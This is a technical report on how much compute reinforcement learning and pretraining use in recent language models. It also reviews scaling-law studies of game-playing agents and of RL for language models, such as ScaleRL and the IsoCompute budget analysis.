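OpenAI and xAI have shown how their RL compute grew, but not how large it was. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it presented a chart on which o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor, o1, but the chart had no scale in FLOP. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, o3's RL compute would have been about 50% of pretraining if o1's was 5%, but only 5% if o1's was 0.5%.

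xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2025. Its launch presentation for Grok 4 also showed a tenfold increase in RL compute, this time over Grok 3's reasoning version, and the bar for Grok 4's RL was about as tall as the bar for pretraining. This is the only public indication from a developer of a leading closed model that RL had caught up.

It is unclear whether the chart's bars show FLOP or GPU-hours. If they show GPU-hours, and xAI's RL used its chips as inefficiently as R1-Zero's apparently did, Grok 4's RL would have used only about an eighth as many operations as its pretraining. But xAI may have used its chips much more efficiently, since it had far more reason to optimise RL at this scale.

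Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, which would be 150 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If RL and pretraining used the same number of FLOP, each took about 2.5 × 10²⁶.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of its estimate for Grok 4, though OpenAI has not confirmed the GPT-5 figure. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) bases its explanation on the economics of pre-training and post-training.

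Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining almost triples the total.

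Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could produce a model that performed as well. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training, beat GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding, and still spend less in total.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. Doing so would have required more experiments and more high-quality tasks than OpenAI had, and larger models run more slowly in training environments. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

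The argument is plausible, but outsiders inferred all of it. The estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures are illustrative, and according to a note in the same article, GPT-4.5 may have cost almost as much as Grok 4, or about $500 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, $200 million buys 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million buys 3.1 × 10²⁶. Both amounts are more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, so the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost does not change which model ranks higher in compute.

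The comparison covers only final training runs. It would change if OpenAI had used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5 and that model's training were counted too. Epoch AI raises this possibility, and DeepSeek's use of specialist models shows that such methods can be a large part of a model's training.

### What outsiders can infer about the 2026 models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have published compute totals for their leading 2026 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would have learned to scale up post-training and would have many more chips. Nobody outside the company can check this prediction directly without a figure from OpenAI.

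Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, estimates that pretraining a large 2026 model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He thinks this figure probably applies to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He bases the estimate on hardware limits. A model can write text at a useful speed only if it fits into the memory of a few racks of Nvidia chips and the chips can read it quickly enough. He concludes that a model of about 10 trillion parameters is practical, and assumes that it uses about an eighth of them, or 1.3 trillion, for each token.

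The amount of text comes from research on the best balance between model size and data. For a model of this design, his assumptions imply about 120 tokens per active parameter, or 156 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.3 × 10¹² × 1.56 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

which matches his figure apart from rounding. He also argues that Anthropic could make a good profit on a model of this size at Mythos 5's price of $10 per million input tokens.

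None of this is direct evidence about Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5. The estimate assumes that the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of active parameters, so compute grows with the square of that number. If the real model has half as many active parameters, the estimate falls by a factor of four, to about 3 × 10²⁶. Price is a weak check, since a company may charge much more than a model costs to run. The estimate also leaves out RL, so it would be too low as a total for an agent with a large RL stage.

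Outside estimates of training compute differ severalfold, even for older models. Nesov supposes that GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 share one pretrained base, and his comparisons imply that pretraining it took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-5 also used that base, its pretraining alone took more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total training compute.

### Has RL overtaken pretraining?

| Model | Training measured | Compared with pretraining | Evidence |
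|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | All post-training | 0.2% | Published GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | RL and data creation | 5.5% | Published GPU-hours; probably about 1% or less in FLOP |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | RL | About 15% of continued pretraining | Published RL time; pretraining time estimated |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL | About equal | Developer's chart, unit unclear |
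| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | All post-training | More than 10% | Developer's statement about cost |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | All post-training | More than 100% | Developer's statement, no total |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL | About 300% | Company executive's statement |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL | About 570% | Company's statement |

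The highest ratios come from Cursor, which did not pay for pretraining. It could put nearly its whole budget into later training because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 and released it for others to use. Developers that pretrain their own models must split their budgets, and those with published GPU-hours or costs spent far more on pretraining than on later training.

RL therefore probably used more compute than pretraining for at least one specialised coding agent, and may have used about as much for Grok 4. There is too little public information to make this comparison for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek's figure rose from 0.2% to more than 10% in a year, although part of the later figure covers fine-tuning and specialist models.

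### How the totals compare with the earlier agents

The table compares each model with OpenAI Five (7.1 × 10²² FLOP) and with the operation count for DeepMind's XLand agents (1.6–6.5 × 10²¹). It gives the gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above OpenAI Five | Above XLand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 2.7–3.3 | Published model size and token count |
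| Composer 2.5 | 1.9–3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4–2.7 | 3.5–4.4 | Cursor's share, with assumed token counts |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 | 3.9–4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 | 4.9–5.5 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| A large 2026 model | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 | 5.3–5.9 | Nesov's inference, pretraining only |

With Ho's higher estimate for XLand, the gaps in the fourth column would be about the same as those for OpenAI Five. The XLand estimate is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of 10, but even the smallest gap in the table is a factor of almost 50.

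Most of the increase came from pretraining, which the game-playing agents largely did without. RL alone shows no comparable increase. R1-Zero's RL took roughly 1.6 × 10²² FLOP if its responses averaged 8,000 tokens. That is close to the 1.3 × 10²² of Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, and less than a tenth of the total for AlphaStar's league. Even if MiniMax's chips had worked as fast during RL as DeepSeek's did in pretraining, M1's RL would have taken 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero.

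In the first half of 2025, the best-documented RL runs for language models were no larger than the biggest runs for board and video games six to eight years earlier. Grok 4's RL run was probably much larger. It used about 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero or AlphaStar if RL was half of Epoch AI's total for the model, and more than 150 times as much if RL performed only an eighth as many operations as pretraining.

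## Do agents trained in games and simulations follow scaling laws?

Agents often follow scaling laws within a single game and a single training method. Researchers have fitted formulas to small runs and used them to predict runs ten to a hundred times larger, usually with modest errors. But the formulas differ from game to game, and in some games they stop working. The largest run in the most thorough test so far used 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than DeepMind's XLand agents, so these laws are a weak basis for predicting how open-ended agents will perform.

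### What a scaling law has to predict

A scaling law is most useful when it holds for a run that nobody has tried yet. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer needs to know before an expensive run: how well the trained agent will perform, how to divide compute between a larger network and more experience, and which settings to use. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each update.

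Developers of language models can use small runs to estimate how training scales because the training text stays the same and the model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. Reinforcement learning (RL) lacks both advantages. An agent generates its own training data, so the data change as it improves and reaches parts of a game that a weaker agent never sees.

Reward can also rise unevenly. Hilton and colleagues give the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that can do this needs little more skill to score 15 or 20, so a curve fitted to early training would miss the jump in reward.

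### Measuring strength by wins

Two-player games offer a smoother measure, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is higher than another's by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied this to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them to play against one another. On each board, the best rating for a given amount of compute started near random play, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reached perfect play. Jones's fit for the rising part is

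Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × board size − 4,400

where C is training compute and a rating of zero is perfect play. Ten times as much compute adds about 510 points. Making the board one row and one column larger takes away 430, so keeping the same rating requires 10^(430/510), or about 7 times, as much compute. By this formula, perfect play on the 9 × 9 board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on larger ones. The prediction errors fell quickly as the fit included more boards. Predicting across board sizes is unusual, because most scaling studies vary the network and keep the difficulty of the task fixed.

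An AlphaZero agent's strength depends on both its training compute and the compute it uses to search ahead before each move. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones found that with ten times as much training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. Training happens once, but search happens at every move, so which option uses less compute overall depends on how much the agent will play.

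Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar straight lines in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They converted each rating r into a playing strength γ, defined by r = 400 × log₁₀(γ). A player's expected share of wins is then its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and a straight line in Elo becomes a power law in strength. For Connect Four they found

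γ ∝ N^0.88 for networks with N parameters that trained until they stopped improving

γ ∝ C^0.55 for networks of the best size for their compute

The exponents for Pentago were 0.87 and 0.55. Combining the two laws gives the best network size for a compute budget:

N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

With ten times as much compute, a developer should make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more play. The sizes of the best agents in the experiments fitted this prediction well.

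An exponent of 0.55 corresponds to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure of 510 for Hex. In *When Agents Slow Down*, a study of language-model agents, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that solving a problem many times independently and keeping the best attempt gains 400 points per tenfold increase in attempts. A player with twice as many attempts as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones had noticed that Hex agents behaved much like this, although a slope of 510 implies that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins slightly more often, 71% of the time. The Connect Four and Pentago slope implies 59%. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that it might come from the games or from Jones's use of deeper networks as well as wider ones.

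### Are AlphaZero's networks too small?

Neumann and Gros also compared their law with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. If the law applied to these systems, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. They give several reasons it might not apply, including the larger boards and the different network design. DeepMind may also have wanted smaller networks because they choose moves faster.

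Another weakness of the comparison is that it measures network size in parameters. Neumann and Gros used fully connected networks, while AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers reuse each weight at all 361 points of the Go board, so AlphaGo Zero's network performs about 361 times as many operations with the same number of parameters. The apparent shortfall could disappear if size were measured in FLOP per forward pass, which Hilton and colleagues suggest may be better for comparing such different designs.

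### Measuring performance in compute

Most simulated tasks have no opponent, so agents trained on them have no Elo rating. Hilton and colleagues replaced reward with intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to train a network from the same family to the same average reward. Suppose it takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP to train an agent that scores 15. Any agent in that family that scores 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, however much compute its own training took.

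This removes the uneven jumps in reward. Across three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, intrinsic performance I approximately followed

I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^(α_N) + (E_c ÷ E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are positive constants that differ between tasks. The first term on the right is the limit set by network size and the second is the limit set by experience. Making either N or E very large removes its term, and the other then determines performance. The best network size for compute C is

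N ∝ C^(1 ÷ (1 + α_N/α_E))

The exponent was about 0.76 for Dota 2 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across all the tasks.

The formula can also estimate how much experience a larger network would need to reach a known score. On the hard version of StarPilot, the estimate is that an infinitely wide network would need about half as many steps as the largest one in the experiment. This helps to choose the network size, but the formula can't predict a score that no agent has reached, because the intrinsic performance of a score is unknown until some agent achieves it.

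The constants in these laws varied much more than the exponents. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training for Dota 2 as for labelling digits. One likely reason is that rewards in Dota 2 often come long after the actions that earned them. To study this effect, Hilton and colleagues changed the digit task's training algorithm to credit each reward to a longer stretch of earlier actions, most of which had nothing to do with it. Except for the shortest stretches, the number of steps needed for 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of the stretch. Long tasks may therefore need far more compute even if the exponent stays the same. The digit task also left out exploration, and the need to explore could make real long tasks harder still.

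### Learning from recordings

Agents that imitate recorded play learn from fixed training data, as language models do. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained such agents on eight Atari games and NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, using 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. As compute increased, the error in predicting the expert's actions fell smoothly and game scores rose smoothly. The researchers used their scaling laws to forecast the performance of larger NetHack agents trained on 40 and 55 billion recorded steps, and the results matched the forecasts. The best agent scored at least 1.7 times as much as earlier neural agents.

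In the Atari games, however, scores followed the scaling laws only up to the level of the expert the agent imitated. The NetHack recordings came from AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules that averages about 17,000 points, while human players average about 127,000. Extending the NetHack curve past 17,000 would make little sense, because the agent would have nothing better to imitate.

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*. Some networks learned to predict the next image and others the player's next action. For image prediction, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.49 with 256 tokens per image and 0.62 with 540. The game was the same in both cases, so the exponent depended partly on how the images were divided into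 tokens.

They measured prediction error instead of having each network play the game, which would have been slow and expensive. To support this shortcut, they reanalysed the Atari and NetHack results and found that lower error correlated almost perfectly with higher scores. This may not hold for agents that learn by playing. Neumann and Gros found that an AlphaZero network's error on positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor guide to its playing strength.

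The table compares the exponents for the best network size.

| Study | Training | Best size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Gros | AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62–0.63 |
| Hilton and colleagues | RL on simple video games | 0.40–0.65 |
| Hilton and colleagues | RL on one-on-one Dota 2 | 0.76 |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Imitation in NetHack | 0.51–0.61 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Image prediction in *Bleeding Edge*, preferred fitting method | 0.49–0.62 |
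| Pearce and colleagues | Imitation in *Bleeding Edge* | 0.32–0.66 |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL on StarPilot and Craftax | 0.43–0.44 |

These differences matter more as compute grows. With 10,000 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.44 implies a network about 60 times larger, and an exponent of 0.76 implies one about 1,100 times larger.

Some of the variation is probably measurement error. For language models, early estimates of the exponent were around 0.73, and more careful work later put it near 0.50. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful enough measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but they consider their own results inconclusive. The newer figures of 0.43 and 0.44 are close to 0.5, though two games are weak evidence for a general rule.

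### Trading experience for compute

In value-based RL, a network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and it can learn from the same stored experience many times. Developers can therefore use extra compute to enlarge the network and to make more updates for each step of experience. The extra updates are useful when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot.

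Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the network size fixed and found that the experience D needed to reach a given score follows

D ≈ D_min + (b ÷ σ)^α

where σ is the number of updates per step of experience and the other symbols are fitted constants. More updates reduce the experience needed, but never below D_min. To avoid having to predict reward, they combined the costs of compute and experience in a single budget, then predicted the best σ for larger budgets. The predictions held for the two largest budgets, which they had left out of the fit. Their networks were small, and they acknowledge that the law needs testing over a wider range of compute.

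Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a third term, which shrinks as the network grows. On four simulated robot tasks, the formula's average error was 10.0% for combinations of σ and network size used in the fit, 14.9% for combinations between them and 18.0% for combinations outside their range. Increasing σ and network size together required the least experience. On average, increasing only the number of updates required 26% more, and increasing only the network size required 11% more. The best balance and the exponents varied by task.

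### The most complete test so far

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict settings, network size and performance together. They used one standard RL algorithm, A2C, in StarPilot and in Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and advances through several levels. Both games generate new levels automatically.

One study searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each of seven compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, trying seven values of each setting with four network sizes. Larger budgets favoured larger batches, while the best learning rate changed little. Scaling laws fitted to the results up to 10¹⁶ FLOP predicted good settings at 10¹⁷. In StarPilot, the predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0, against 32.3 for the best settings in the search. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

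For network size, they trained several networks at each budget and fitted a curve to find the best one. They measured size as M, the training FLOP per frame of experience, because both games' networks had convolutional layers. The results were

M ≈ 5.3 × C^0.44 for StarPilot

M ≈ 0.53 × C^0.43 for Craftax

Total compute is M multiplied by the number of frames, so the best number of frames grows slightly faster with compute than the best network size. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times the largest budget in the fit, the predicted best network size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The StarPilot error had little effect on performance, because networks somewhat larger or smaller than the best one performed almost as well.

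To predict performance, they adapted Elo for games with one player. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels, and for each pair, the agent with the higher score on a level won that level. They fitted ratings to these results and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether reward rises evenly. The law for StarPilot is

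Elo = 240.97 × log₁₀(C) − 3,186

and at 10¹⁹ FLOP it gives

240.97 × 19 − 3,186 ≈ 1,392

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Similar laws for average reward gave much worse predictions, especially in Craftax.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the StarPilot agent reached a rating of 1,312, which was 80 points below the scaling law's prediction. An agent with the predicted rating would beat it on about 61% of levels. Under the scaling law, a rating of 1,312 should take only about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the agent performed as if it had used less than half its actual compute. This is a fairly small error for a prediction at 100 times the compute covered by the data.

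However, gains may be starting to fall below the scaling laws' predictions. For networks of the predicted size, increasing compute from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP added 210 points in StarPilot, compared with a predicted 241, and 123 in Craftax, just over half the predicted 224. The predicted network size may also have been wrong at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where Zheng and colleagues tried only one size per game.

The Craftax agent still set a record, scoring 54.0% against the previous best of 20.6%. It learned from 135 billion frames, about 34 times the 4 billion used by the earlier agent, because the team chose to make the best use of compute rather than experience. The record shows what more compute and experience can achieve, but not that the method learns more from the same amount of experience.

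Finding the laws also took a lot of compute. The search for settings at 10¹⁷ FLOP per run covered 196 combinations, each run five times, for a total of about 10²⁰ FLOP. A single run at 10¹⁹ FLOP takes a tenth of that. A less thorough search might have been enough, but a study like this saves compute only if the final run is very large or many later runs use the results.

### When a larger network does worse

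Craftax also departed from the usual pattern at small budgets. At 10¹⁴ FLOP, a larger network did better than a smaller one. The smaller one did better at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the larger one did better again at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents replaced one skill with another. The agents first learned to fight enemies, which is easier than finding the entrance to the dungeon on the next level. On most levels an agent must defeat enemies to move on, but the first level's exit is always open. Once the agents learned to use it, they stopped fighting. They could then reuse the capacity they had used for fighting, so a larger network had little advantage, while the smaller network could see more frames for the same compute. The agents' records of fights won and dungeons entered support this explanation. The researchers connect it to Ray interference, in which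 learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

A more lasting failure occurs in the board games Checkers and Oware. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that AlphaZero agents improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. Players remove pieces in both games, so many different matches end in the same few nearly empty positions, which appear often in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these late positions better but openings worse. The largest network learned to evaluate openings early in training and later partly lost this ability. Openings matter more because a search can usually find the right move in a nearly empty position without much help from the network.

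The cause is still uncertain. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the evidence for Checkers is less clear than for Oware. Even so, a scaling law fitted to the smaller Oware networks would have predicted the opposite of what happened to the larger ones.

### Can these laws predict open-ended agents?

The largest run by Zheng and colleagues used 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ho's central estimate for the XLand agents is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 7,800 times as much. Counting operations gives a lower estimate of 1.6–6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 160 to 650 times as much. Both gaps are larger than the hundredfold range over which Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions.

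Each StarPilot level has a maximum score, and two agents that both reach it tie, which can limit how far the scaling law extends. At 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, the law predicts a rating of about 2,330, which means beating the 10¹⁹ FLOP agent on 99.7% of levels. That could happen only if the 10¹⁹ FLOP agent almost never reached the maximum score. Hex and Connect Four showed a similar limit, with ratings that stopped rising once agents approached perfect play.

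An open-ended world might not have such a ceiling, but these laws leave out the number and variety of its tasks. DeepMind's AdA, for example, did better with more tasks and with a teacher. Jones's law for Hex includes board size, but it covers only one game.

The Elo method could work for open-ended agents, because it requires only a way to decide which of two agents did better on the same task. Liu and colleagues already use it to combine results from tasks with different scoring systems. However, a rating only compares agents with one another, so it would not show whether an agent could build a bridge or follow an unfamiliar instruction.

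Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law could cover every RL environment, because the order in which an agent learns and forgets skills depends on the game and the algorithm. A developer would therefore need new experiments for each kind of open-ended agent. To predict a run of 7.8 × 10²² FLOP while staying within the hundredfold range of their test, the developer would need trial runs of up to 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 78 times the compute of their largest.

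## How much does extra reinforcement learning improve language-model agents?

Extra reinforcement learning (RL) usually raises a language model's scores on the kind of problem it trains on, but the gains from any given method eventually level off. In the best-documented experiments, researchers used the first part of a run to predict results at two to three times the compute. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. A few developers have published training curves for agents that use tools over long tasks, but nobody appears to have tested an RL scaling law for such agents.

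### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe RL progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R(C) is the model's success rate on problems kept out of training, after an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is its success rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate it would approach with unlimited compute.
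- C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. A larger B squeezes the gain into a narrower range of compute.

The formula applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems. The table shows two hypothetical methods that both start from a 20% success rate, with B equal to 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling 60%, C_mid 1,000 | Ceiling 50%, C_mid 300 |
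|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 49.9% |

A developer who compared these methods at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a large run. Fitting the curve to each method's early results could reveal the mistake, because it estimates the method's performance ceiling separately from how fast the method improves.

### Ceiling and speed in a 400,000-GPU-hour study

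Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers software could check. They held out 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training updates. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They first compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and repeated it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, reversing one choice each time.

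Two technical changes raised the ceiling in the early comparisons. The first changed how the model learns from attempts generated by an outdated version of itself. DAPO, a common method, ignores tokens whose probability has shifted too far. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced, still uses those tokens but limits their weight, and it reached a much higher ceiling. The second change was to compute the network's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the difference between the token probabilities computed during text generation and those computed during training. This raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

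Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Allowing 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to higher scores later. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

Other choices mainly affected how fast training approached its performance ceiling. When attempts were generated continuously instead of in separate rounds, training reached nearly the same ceiling with less compute because the chips were idle less. Different ways of rescaling rewards had little effect on the speed or the ceiling.

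The distinction between changes that affect the ceiling and changes that affect speed was less clear in the ScaleRL tests. Reversing any single choice, even the switch from DAPO to CISPO, left the ceiling about the same. Some changes may therefore raise a weak method's ceiling only by fixing a fault that a better method avoids in another way. When Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points either way, so they treat differences below 2 points as noise.

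### How good were the predictions?

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on faster chips and with a much smaller model. A curve fitted to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest 1,500 GPU-hours, predicted that the model would level off at 64.5%, and it levelled off at about 65%. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted results up to 45,000.

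These forecasts are accurate, but they cover only a factor of two to three in compute. The main forecast was also fairly easy to make. Far above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ C^B, so with the fitted B of 1.70, each doubling of compute closes 69% of the remaining distance. If the curve was already flattening by 50,000 GPU-hours, a large error was unlikely.

The S-shaped curve still did better than a power law fitted to the same half of the run. The power law predicted a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the fit left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% with or without those hours.

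A scaling formula doesn't help if training breaks down. The team's original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its responses exceeded the length limit. A small developer could fit a good curve to shorter runs of such a method and never learn that it fails in a longer one.

### The straight-line alternative

Some researchers use a simpler formula without a ceiling:

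R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C ÷ C_ref)

where b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the model's original score. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of percentage points. Meta has reported gains of this form for its Muse Spark model, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

Around C_mid, the S-shaped curve is almost straight on a logarithmic scale, so both formulas can fit the same results but predict different ones with further training. To compare them, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates and continued training until the 350th, when each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at the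 200th.

Predictions worked well on mathematics tests but were less reliable for programming and planning. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, which increasingly overestimated the mixed run's scores as they began to level off. The questions came from separate benchmarks rather than the training collection, which made this a harder test than the one for ScaleRL and closer to what a developer wants to know.

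The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the mixed run's fitted ceiling is 48.5% when compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is measured in updates. The mathematics-only run's fitted ceiling is 100%, with a C_mid of more than a million GPU-hours, although the run had used only a few thousand.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model of RL, in which training makes a language model more likely to choose strategies that work. The derivation justifies each formula only over a limited range, and the possible error grows with the square of that range, so it doesn't support using either formula at 100 times the compute.

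### New abilities or better reliability?

A higher score may mean that a model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. In the same study, the mathematics-trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

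On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition for school students, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. This is a loss of only two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times and the other once, so it could be chance. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. RL can therefore extend what a model can do in practice, at least where success was initially rare.

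Improving at mathematics did not consistently make the models better at using tools. On a test of tool calls, the mathematics training lowered Qwen's score from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one of its failures, Qwen made the correct call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call several times.

### Dividing an RL budget

The same amount of RL compute can buy different kinds of practice. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget as

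C = P × n × M

where C is the total number of attempts, P is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, for example, about a million attempts would pay for 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or for 64 updates with 512.

The number of attempts per problem matters because the usual training method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average for the same problem. If all attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. More attempts make a mix of successes and failures more likely, but allow fewer training updates on the same compute budget.

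In experiments using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems that it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and raising it to 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off sooner. Successes were so rare that, with very large groups of attempts, most of the compute went to problems from which the model still learned nothing.

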